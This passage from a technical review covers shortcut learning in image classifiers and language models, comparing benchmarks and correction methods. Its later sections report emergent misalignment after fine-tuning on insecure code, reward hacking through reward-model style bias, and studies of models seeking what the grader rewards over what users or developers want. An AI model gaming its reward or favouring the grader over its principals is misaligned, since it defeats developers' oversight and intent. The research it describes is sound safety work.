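| Cautious | 80 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitive | 95 of 100 | 100 of 900 | 89% | 49% |

The second model has higher worst-class accuracy, but about half of its alarms are false. Whether it is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

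### When benchmarks disagree

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) analysed published SubpopBench results and found that the ranking of methods often differs between datasets. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, which shows 60 kinds of object in six contexts.

However, the reversal depends on the test condition. In SubpopBench's results without any group labels, DFR had the highest score on both datasets. The NICO++ scores also look imprecise. Reweighting scored exactly 25.0% in all three runs and classifier retraining exactly 33.3%, which suggests that the worst group contains only a few test images.

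Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training must produce clearly different accuracies across groups.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark must agree most with others in which the shortcut causes a similar amount of difficulty.

Testing convergent validity requires a measure of that difficulty. The correlation between label and shortcut isn't enough, because a network that receives only grey images cannot use colour, however strong the correlation. Bell and colleagues therefore train one model with ERM and another with inverse-group-size weights, and compare how well they explain the labels of the worst test group:

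$$K = \log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

For a single picture, a K of 1.32 would mean that reweighting raised the probability of the correct label from, say, 20% to 75%. As a check, they changed Waterbirds in ways that should affect its difficulty. K rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

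| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM accuracy across groups | Spread of worst-group accuracy across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

(Both spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. A higher value in the last column means that agreement with other benchmarks falls faster as their K values move apart.)

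ImageNetBG, which tests whether classifiers depend on backgrounds, fails all three requirements. MultiNLI fails only convergent validity, but this result is less certain because most of the benchmarks it is compared with contain images, and Bell and colleagues note that K values from image and language networks are not comparable. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so shortcuts don't seem to be its main difficulty, which makes its disagreement with Waterbirds less surprising.

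Of the 22 methods, classifier retraining, reweighting, resampling and group DRO were the most consistent across the benchmarks, with high worst-group accuracy and little variation. All of them rely on simple changes to how much each group or class counts.

For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest computing K and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In their test, this gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets. Averaged over all eight, the chosen methods scored about 0.3 points higher than group DRO but about 0.5 points lower than resampling every time, which would also have been simpler. The shortfall was mainly due to a poor choice on MetaShift. Computing K also requires group labels, and errors in those labels make K less reliable.

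### Very little minority data

Delzer and Bender ran a much harsher test in their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. To imitate medical projects with little data, they gave most of their datasets only 800 training and 200 validation images. Each minority group made up 1% of the data, which in these datasets meant eight training images and two validation images. Both classes had a minority group in the *symmetric* versions, but only one did in the *asymmetric* versions.

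The comparison applied each correction to the same small image network, which had been trained from random weights with ERM. It included DFR, group DRO and several methods based on *explainable AI*, which is meant to show what a network's decisions depend on. One of these, RR-ClArC, finds the direction in the representation that corresponds to the shortcut and penalises the network for responding to it.

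#### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Another was *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), which Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*. A *counterfactual* here is a version of an image with just enough changed to alter the network's answer. CFKD uses counterfactuals to create the missing minority examples:

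1. An image generator alters each training image until the biased network changes its prediction.
2. A teacher, such as a human expert, decides whether the altered image really belongs to the new class.
3. If it doesn't, the image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The network trains again on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose a network trained to detect smiles relies on a watermark that is usually bolder on smiling faces. The generator might change the network's prediction to "smiling" by only darkening the watermark on an unsmiling face. The teacher still labels the face unsmiling, so the altered image becomes a new bias-conflicting example. If the generator changes the mouth instead, the teacher also labels the face smiling. The original method added these images to the training data too, but Delzer and Bender discarded them because they usually belong to groups that are already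 large.

CFKD can work even when the original data contain no conflicting examples. It needs no group labels, but it relies on a teacher to supply the right answers. In this study, the teacher was a second network trained on a group-balanced version of the data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods did not have.

#### Results with few images

The table shows *average group accuracy*, the plain average of the accuracies on the four groups. DFR, group DRO and RR-ClArC used the correct group labels.

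| Task (shortcut) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, symmetric (watermark) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, symmetric (gender) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Blond hair, asymmetric (gender) | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Tumour tissue, symmetric (hospital's colour cast) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
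| Tumour tissue, asymmetric (hospital's colour cast) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles (follicle size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the study's nine datasets and was the only method with a clear gain on hair colour. Its results on tumour tissue were mixed. In the asymmetric version of that dataset, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2% with CFKD but rose to 75.6% with group DRO. Delzer and Bender could not explain CFKD's failure, because judging whether an altered tissue image is realistic takes expert knowledge.

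The comparison put both older methods, group DRO and DFR, at a disadvantage. The study applied group DRO to a network that had usually fitted every training image already, so the losses group DRO had to work with were very small. DFR normally uses new images, but on most datasets it had to reuse 32 training images, and the network usually classified all of them correctly before the correction began. DFR did much better on the follicle dataset, where it had 372 images and the network had not yet fitted them all.

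Delzer and Bender suggest that refitting only the final layer may not be enough for simple features like those in Squares. But in their own experiments, CFKD also refitted only the final layer and reached 94.5%, so the network's features must have been good enough and DFR must have lacked suitable data.

This study isn't fully independent either. Bender helped invent CFKD, and both authors worked on *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, which developed it further. The results show that CFKD can be valuable when minority images are scarce and a reliable teacher is available, but not that it would beat group DRO or DFR under the conditions those methods were designed for.

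#### Choosing a model by luck

If a minority group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Getting one of those images right or wrong changes the average accuracy over four groups by 12.5 points.

In a symmetric dataset, a model that is right on half of all minority images has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four minority validation images correctly. If 50 such models made independent errors, the chance that at least one would get a perfect score by luck would be about 96%. Real candidates make similar errors, so the chance is lower, but it still rises with the number of settings tried.

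Delzer and Bender saw this problem in several methods. One was P-ClArC, which removes the shortcut's direction from the representation. On the follicle images, they chose the version with the best validation score, and it reached 76.6% on the test images. Another version, which differed only in how it estimated the direction, would have reached 81.1%. Group DRO and DFR were less prone to the problem because they had fewer settings to tune.

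CFKD chooses a model by *feedback accuracy* instead of group accuracy. Feedback accuracy is the share of altered images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. It should rise as the network stops responding to the shortcut, but it is only as reliable as the teacher and the image generator.

#### Finding groups from explanation maps

Delzer and Bender also tested the methods with group labels inferred by *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy). For each image, SpRAy makes a heatmap of how much each part contributed to the network's decision. It then links similar heatmaps in a graph and clusters them. One cluster might contain images where the network relied on the mouth, and another images where it relied on the watermark. A person inspects the clusters and decides which ones reflect a shortcut.

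SpRAy recovered the groups in Squares almost perfectly. On the symmetric smiling task, it assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the minority group, but only six of them belonged there. It produced no usable groups for hair colour, where the clusters often reflected the colour of the background instead of gender. On the tumour images, the clusters sometimes reflected a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. Fully automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually had to draw the cluster boundaries by hand.

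These failures also revealed possible shortcuts the researchers had not planned. The study measured accuracy only for groups based on the planned shortcut, so a corrected network could have relied on an unplanned shortcut without lowering its score.

### Several shortcuts at once

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a dataset contains more than one shortcut. Each image in its UrbanCars dataset shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The task is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Urban cars usually appear against urban backgrounds with objects such as fire hydrants, and country cars against rural backgrounds with objects such as cows.

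Each cue matches the label in 95% of the training images, and the two cues are independent within each class. So neither cue matches the label in only 0.25% of images, or about 10 of the 4,000 in each class, based on the dataset sizes in the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*.

Worst-group accuracy mainly reflects the images in which both cues mislead. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how far accuracy falls when only the background misleads and when only the object does. They found that many existing methods, including some designed to remove shortcuts, reduced reliance on one cue but increased it on the other.

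The same team found that many of ImageNet's training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, which networks can use as a shortcut. They created ImageNet-W by adding a similar watermark to every validation image. The accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across the models they tested was 10.7 points. Large models pretrained on much more data did better, but they were all affected.

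One comparison on ImageNet-W shows why a single measure can mislead. Training on pictures with altered textures, which discourages reliance on texture, reduced the overall drop in accuracy caused by the watermark from 26.7 to 17.3 points. But it increased the watermark's gain in accuracy on cartons from 40 to 52 points, which suggests that the network relied more on the watermark for that class.

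#### Why removing one shortcut can hurt

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a mathematical explanation. It applies to a linear model with independent features, trained on images in which editing has made some shortcuts random. Each feature gets a strength s, the log-odds that it agrees with the label. If the core feature points to the right answer, the model is correct when

$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j > 0$$

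The sums include only the shortcuts that training has not removed. For example, suppose that the core feature is right 90% of the time and that the background and object each agree with the label 95% of the time, as in UrbanCars. The strengths are then 2.20, 2.94 and 2.94. A positive total in the table means a correct answer:

| Group | Nothing removed | Object removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
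| Both cues help | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Only the object misleads | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Only the background misleads | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Both cues mislead | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

At first, a helpful object cancels out a misleading background, so removing the object's influence makes the model start to fail when only the background misleads. The lowest total still rises, from −3.69 to −0.75. Alavi proves that, in the model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy in general, though it can lower the accuracy of individual groups. Experiments with deep networks on artificial and real images showed the same pattern.

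The theory also covers mistakes in the edited images. An image editor might accidentally change the car as well as the background, and an automatic checker might accept the result. The share of such errors that the model can tolerate is

$$\delta^* = \frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}$$

where p is the reliability of the core feature, R is the total strength of the remaining shortcuts, and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. With a 90% reliable core feature and one remaining shortcut that agrees with the label 80% of the time, the limit is 12.5%. With no shortcuts left, it is 50%. Similar errors could affect CFKD if its teacher makes mistakes, although the formula does not directly apply to it.

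#### Methods for several shortcuts

Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble uses edited training images to counter several shortcuts at once. It requires knowing what kinds of shortcut exist but not which images contain them.

Alavi's own method, PEEL, looks for shortcuts one at a time. It tries edits, measures how much each changes the network's output, and trains on those that change it more than edits known to be irrelevant. One version also proposes the edits, by comparing images that are difficult for the network with images it classifies confidently. When this version could choose from the exact edits used to build the benchmarks, it beat methods with group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. With edits made by an image generator, it improved on ERM on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore producing reliable edits.

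*MiMu* (2025) proposes a method to reduce transformer networks' reliance on several shortcuts, but does not claim to eliminate it. Its experiments suggest that adding a weak shortcut can make a model rely less on a strong one. How shortcuts interact in ordinary training remains unclear.

#### More classes and slower shortcuts

In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared eight methods on five image datasets. They introduced two datasets with four classes each, SpuCoSun with 16 groups and SpuCoAnimals with 8. All the methods had difficulty closing the gap between average and worst-group accuracy when there were more groups. More classes made it harder to improve worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy.

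They also made two versions of SpuCoSun, one with a shortcut that networks learn quickly and one with a more varied shortcut that they learn later. Networks still learned both shortcuts before the core feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Fast shortcut | Slow shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
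| DFR | 68.2% | 67.3% |

JTT and SPARE, which both infer groups from a network's behaviour, did worse with the slow shortcut. This fits the idea that a network's early mistakes reveal the groups less clearly when it takes longer to learn the shortcut. Joshi and colleagues conclude that slow shortcuts are harder for such methods in general, but one of them, EIIL, had slightly higher worst-group accuracy with the slow shortcut and a smaller gap between worst-group and average accuracy.

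### What a fair comparison must report

A worst-group score is hard to interpret without knowing which group labels the method used and whether it used them for training, tuning or both. A fair comparison should also account for other information the method had, such as CFKD's teacher or a library of edits that match the benchmark's shortcuts.

A comparison should state how many examples of each minority group the validation set contains. If the true accuracy on a group is about 80%, measuring it to within five points with 95% confidence takes roughly 250 examples. UrbanCars has about 62 validation images per group, which gives a margin of about ten points. With fewer images, small differences between candidate models are weak evidence of which is better.

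The tuning budget matters because the methods can be very sensitive to their settings. Joshi and colleagues found that a poor choice could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points, even within carefully selected ranges. For methods that infer groups, they propose tuning by checking the quality of the inferred groups, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to train a final model for every setting. A comparison should give each method a similar tuning budget and report how many settings were tried for each.

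Finally, researchers should start all the methods from the same base model and report how it was pretrained. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy consistently improved when they pretrained on larger and more varied image collections instead of standard ImageNet. A new method tested on a stronger base model could therefore appear to remove a shortcut even though much of its gain came from better features.

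## Do the methods carry over to language models?

Researchers have adapted both reweighting and feature separation to language models, and either can reduce reliance on a shortcut. But groups are harder to define in text. A Waterbirds picture has one label and one background, whereas a chatbot's answer has a length, a tone, a layout and many other properties, and there may be no single correct answer. Language models also learn many features, and some shortcuts, from *pretraining* on large amounts of text. Their later training often uses rewards instead of labels, so a shortcut can affect what a model does as well as how it classifies.

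### Pretraining and conflicting examples

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) showed in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that models trained on MultiNLI relied on word overlap. In that dataset, a premise that contains every word of the hypothesis usually entails it. Their test set, HANS, includes many cases where this rule fails. For example, "the doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but does not entail that sentence. BERT, a leading pretrained model at the time, got most such cases wrong.

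In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations Using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied why pretrained models tend to cope better with shortcuts than models trained from scratch. They found that pretraining helps a model generalise from the few training examples that conflict with the shortcut. When those examples were very scarce, pretrained models did as badly as those trained from scratch.

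More pretraining helps with some shortcuts more than others. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used ERM to train BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained on more text. On HANS, where always answering "entailment" would score 50%, BERT scored about 52% and RoBERTa scored 74%. On CivilComments, however, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, lower than BERT's 59.0%.

Pretrained models can also have shortcuts before anyone trains them for a specific task. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model hospital discharge notes and asked about 16 diseases for which gender should not affect the answer. Changing only the patient's stated gender changed 25.1% of the answers. Their method, which adjusts the scores for "yes" and "no" based on how the model's preference develops across its layers, only reduced this to 21.5%.

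### Writing the group labels as rules

Ravuru and Srivastava propose a way to define groups in text without human annotators. A large language model reads unlabelled examples and writes short computer rules for patterns it finds, such as a negation word in the hypothesis. The method keeps rules whose correlation with a label holds in a second sample. It then edits texts to remove each pattern while preserving their meaning, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

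The last check matters because a model may ignore a strong correlation. One rule matched examples with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of the associated label were ten times as high in these examples, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on the rule.

The remaining rules supply the group labels for DFR. On CivilComments, DFR with these labels raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with human labels. The rules covered six of the eight identity groups, missing only "male" and "female". A simpler search for the most predictive single words found only insults.

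DFR did not help on MultiNLI, where a *product of experts* gave the best result on HANS. This method trains a small model on the shortcut patterns alone and combines its predictions with the main model's, so the main model gains little by learning the same patterns. The version that also reweighted the groups raised BERT's HANS accuracy to 65.0%. Rules that define such patterns can describe words, lengths and layouts, but not a writer's tone or an unstated attitude.

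Group DRO clearly improved BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used it to choose how much weight to give each source of pretraining text, such as Wikipedia or web pages. It treated the sources as groups and trained a small model with group DRO to find the weights. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with those weights scored 6.5 points higher on downstream tasks than one trained with the standard weights. Group DRO can therefore be useful for large language models, but this result doesn't show that it removes their shortcuts, because the groups were not combinations of label and shortcut.

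### Fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* continues a pretrained model's training on a smaller dataset. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. The effect did not appear when they presented the same code as educational.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats fine-tuning on insecure code as a case of shortcut learning. The examples teach the task of writing insecure code, but they also share a persona, someone who hides harmful intent. Every example has both, so reweighting has no conflicting examples to use.

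Their method, GRASP, is a form of feature separation that acts on the changes to the network's weights:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a compact update ΔW for many of the weight matrices.
2. Split each update into components by singular value decomposition. Each component connects one input direction, v, to one output direction, u. Keep the u and v of the strongest component.
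3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again, removing that component from every gradient g:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\,uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}$$

The term in angle brackets measures how much of the gradient lies along the component. Whatever the original model had stored along that component remains, but fine-tuning can't add to it.

The strongest component should represent the persona if the persona pushes every example's gradient in the same direction while the task pushes in many. Insecure code, for instance, includes many different kinds of vulnerability. Write u_S and v_S for the persona's true directions, a for the average strength of its push, m for the size of the task's average gradient and r for the number of directions over which the task spreads. Under these assumptions, and ignoring a noise term that shrinks as the dataset grows,

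$$|u\cdot u_S|\,|v\cdot v_S| \;\ge\; 1-\frac{2m}{a\sqrt{r}}$$

If the persona's push is five times as strong as the task's and the task spreads over 25 directions, the match is at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match.

The main experiment used a 32-billion-parameter coding model and 800 answers to general questions:

| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned, excluding incoherent answers | Misaligned, including them | Insecure-code task |
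|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| Direction found from labelled answers, two passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP therefore removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the task score. The task was to write vulnerable code, so the score shows that GRASP was selective, not that it preserved a useful skill. Misalignment was measured on 800 answers to only eight questions. Even if those answers were independent, the test could easily have missed a true misalignment rate of up to about 0.4%.

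In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. A third test used financial advice from Reddit posts, 70% of which leaned right politically. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 34% to 47%, while GRASP raised it to 40%. But both fine-tuned models gave less substantive financial advice than the original model, so this test doesn't show that GRASP preserves a useful skill.

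#### Removing the weakest components instead

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, did nearly the opposite. They fine-tuned all the weights of three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks. They then subtracted the original weights, split the difference into components and kept only the strongest 5% to 20%. This reduced the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

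The method requires no further training, but choosing how many components to keep is a problem. Sun and Troitskii report the setting that narrowed the gap most within the two-point limit, and finding that setting requires group labels. They measured the gap on the same data they used to choose the setting, so the reported reductions are probably somewhat too large.

The shortcut was in the strongest component in one study and the weakest in the other, perhaps because the shortcuts differed in how consistently they accompanied the behavior being learned. The persona was present in every insecure-code example, whereas identity words in CivilComments predict toxicity only some of the time. A test with film reviews fits this explanation. When an added marker perfectly identified the negative reviews, removing weak components did not separate the shortcut from the task, and the bias disappeared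 only as the model returned to its original weights. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut would therefore struggle to decide which components to remove.

### Reward models

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, which scores answers according to what people are likely to prefer. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt x, where people preferred y⁺ to y⁻. The loss on a pair is

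$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

where r is the score and σ turns the difference into a probability. If people usually preferred the longer answer, length can become a shortcut. The chatbot then learns to produce whatever scores well, so it may exploit the shortcut far more than the original answers did. This is a form of *reward hacking*.

#### Reweighting the preference pairs

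*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reweighted the training pairs of a 9-billion-parameter reward model and measured the model's reliance on style with RM-Bench, a benchmark that contains short, detailed and formatted versions of each answer. In the Easy set, the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the worse one. In the Hard set, the reverse is true, so these are the bias-conflicting examples. In the Normal set, both answers have the same style.

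To choose the weights, they sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained reward model. If versions with a lower loss on one training pair also tend to have a lower loss on the Hard set, then giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. These measured effects are called *susceptibilities*. With χ as the table of susceptibilities, the weight of pair j is

$$\rho_j = 1+\alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger}d\mu)_j$$

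Here dμ is the desired change in the three losses, χ† converts it into the smallest suitable change in the weights, and α sets the strength. They chose dμ = (2, −1, −2) to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the roughly 5% of pairs that received negative weights.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
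| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

The accuracy gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so the new model relied less on style. But it was no better at judging content, since its accuracy on Normal, where style doesn't help, did not improve.

The gains were also uneven. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat but barely changed on code. On safe requests that a chatbot should answer, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. A full answer to such a request is usually longer than a refusal, so penalising length favours refusals. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to a small class of training pairs. One advantage of reweighting is that developers can inspect the examples that cause a side effect.

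The researchers chose the weights using losses on RM-Bench, so RM-Bench is not an independent test. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, another benchmark, even though they had also consulted it when choosing their settings. But the same weights reduced bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters from the same family, so the weights seem to reflect something about the data as well as the original model.

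#### Separating quality from style

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the reward model's representation into a reward part and a leftover part. Its method, CausalRM, computes the score from the reward part alone and compresses that part to discard unnecessary information. A decoder learns to reconstruct the full representation from both parts. An adversary learns to predict people's preferences from the leftover part, while a gradient reversal layer trains the encoder to make those predictions fail.

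This differs from the adversarial methods described earlier, in which the adversary tries to predict the shortcut from the features used for the task. Here, nothing directly keeps the shortcut out of the reward part. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the adversary pushes length out of the leftover part, and training the decoder then encourages the reward part to store it. Compression is the main pressure against storing it there.

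CausalRM lost little accuracy when its training data contained a planted shortcut. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in training. In testing, the phrase appeared in 30% of each. Compared with training on unaltered data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and 1.7 for CausalRM. It fell by 4.0 for InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the representation without splitting it, so compression may account for much of the protection.

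The length results show why developers should measure a shortcut before correcting it. On maths problems, the standard reward model gave lower scores to longer answers, so a correction that assumed a preference for length would have lowered those scores further. CausalRM's average score hardly varied with length.

Yang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a language model on maths. Its accuracy was 66.9% before this training. Afterwards it was 74.0% with CausalRM, 67.8% with the standard reward model and 48.0% with InfoRM. InfoRM's drop in accuracy shows that resisting a planted phrase in dialogue doesn't guarantee a reliable reward for another task.

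### Agents that call tools

A model can also follow a shortcut when choosing an action, even if its final answer is correct. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions, with the option of searching the web or running Python code. The training data contained 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 maths problems, for which code helps. They added an irrelevant cue, such as a made-up web index number, to every factual question and no maths problem.

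Adding the same cue to school maths problems after training raised the rate of web searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so checking only the answers would have missed almost all of the effect.

They also varied how often another cue, an instruction about the format of the answer, appeared with factual questions instead of maths problems. The table shows how much the cue raised the search rate on a harder set of maths problems:

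| Cue examples that were factual questions | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in search rate (points) | 21.7 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

At 50%, the cue gives no information about the type of question. Rebalancing would achieve the same thing, so it should work if the developers know the cue. The exact threshold is uncertain because each setting had only one training run.

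Programming cues had much less effect. When the researchers added them to the maths problems in training, the agent did not learn to run code on factual questions that contained them. It also improved little at maths, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent associates a cue with a tool only after learning to use that tool well. The cue's meaning also seems to matter, since adding programming cues to factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

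Their remedy was to penalise each unnecessary tool call, as judged by another language model:

$$\text{reward} = \text{reward for the answer} - 0.5 \times \text{number of unnecessary calls}$$

A correct answer is worth 1, so two unnecessary calls cancel it out. With this penalty, the cues raised the search rate by no more than 0.3 points. The penalty is neither a group-robust nor a disentanglement method, because it supervises the agent's decision directly instead of rebalancing the data or changing the representation. It depends on a judge that can recognise when a tool is necessary. The penalty's effect is reported only on maths problems, so it is unclear whether it also discourages useful searches on factual questions.

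### When a strategy never fails in training

More varied training can discourage a shortcut that works in only some environments. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in some levels would create conflicting examples, in which running right fails.

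But in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere. One of these is *reward-seeking*, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing that.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how such a trait can spread, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait z is

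$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

where w is how strongly training reinforces a response and w̄ is its average. In a small simulation, a trait that had no effect on the reward still became more common when it was correlated with the quality that did. A trait that never appeared could not spread.

A simplified calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose each update in which a strategy succeeds raises its odds by 5%, and training has 200 updates. With one environment, reward-seeking and a habit suited to that environment both benefit from all 200. With 20 environments, a habit suited to just one of them benefits from only 10 updates, which raise its odds by 63%. Reward-seeking still benefits from all 200, and its odds rise about 17,000-fold. *Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a toy model, that enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

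Højmark and colleagues found some evidence of reward-seeking in a real model. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose the rewarded behavior more often. This suggests that reinforcement learning can encourage reward-seeking, but does not show that varied training was the cause.

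Neither reweighting nor an invariance penalty can remove a strategy that always succeeds, because reweighting needs conflicting examples and an invariance penalty needs environments in which the strategy's success varies. GRASP can work without conflicting examples, but only if the unwanted behaviour has a strong and consistent effect on the weights.

Correcting the grader's mistakes would improve the model's behaviour during training, but a reward-seeking model would then pursue the corrected reward. Its strategy fails only when it is wrong about what the grader rewards. Developers could create such cases by giving the model false beliefs about its grader, much as Højmark and colleagues did to measure reward-seeking.
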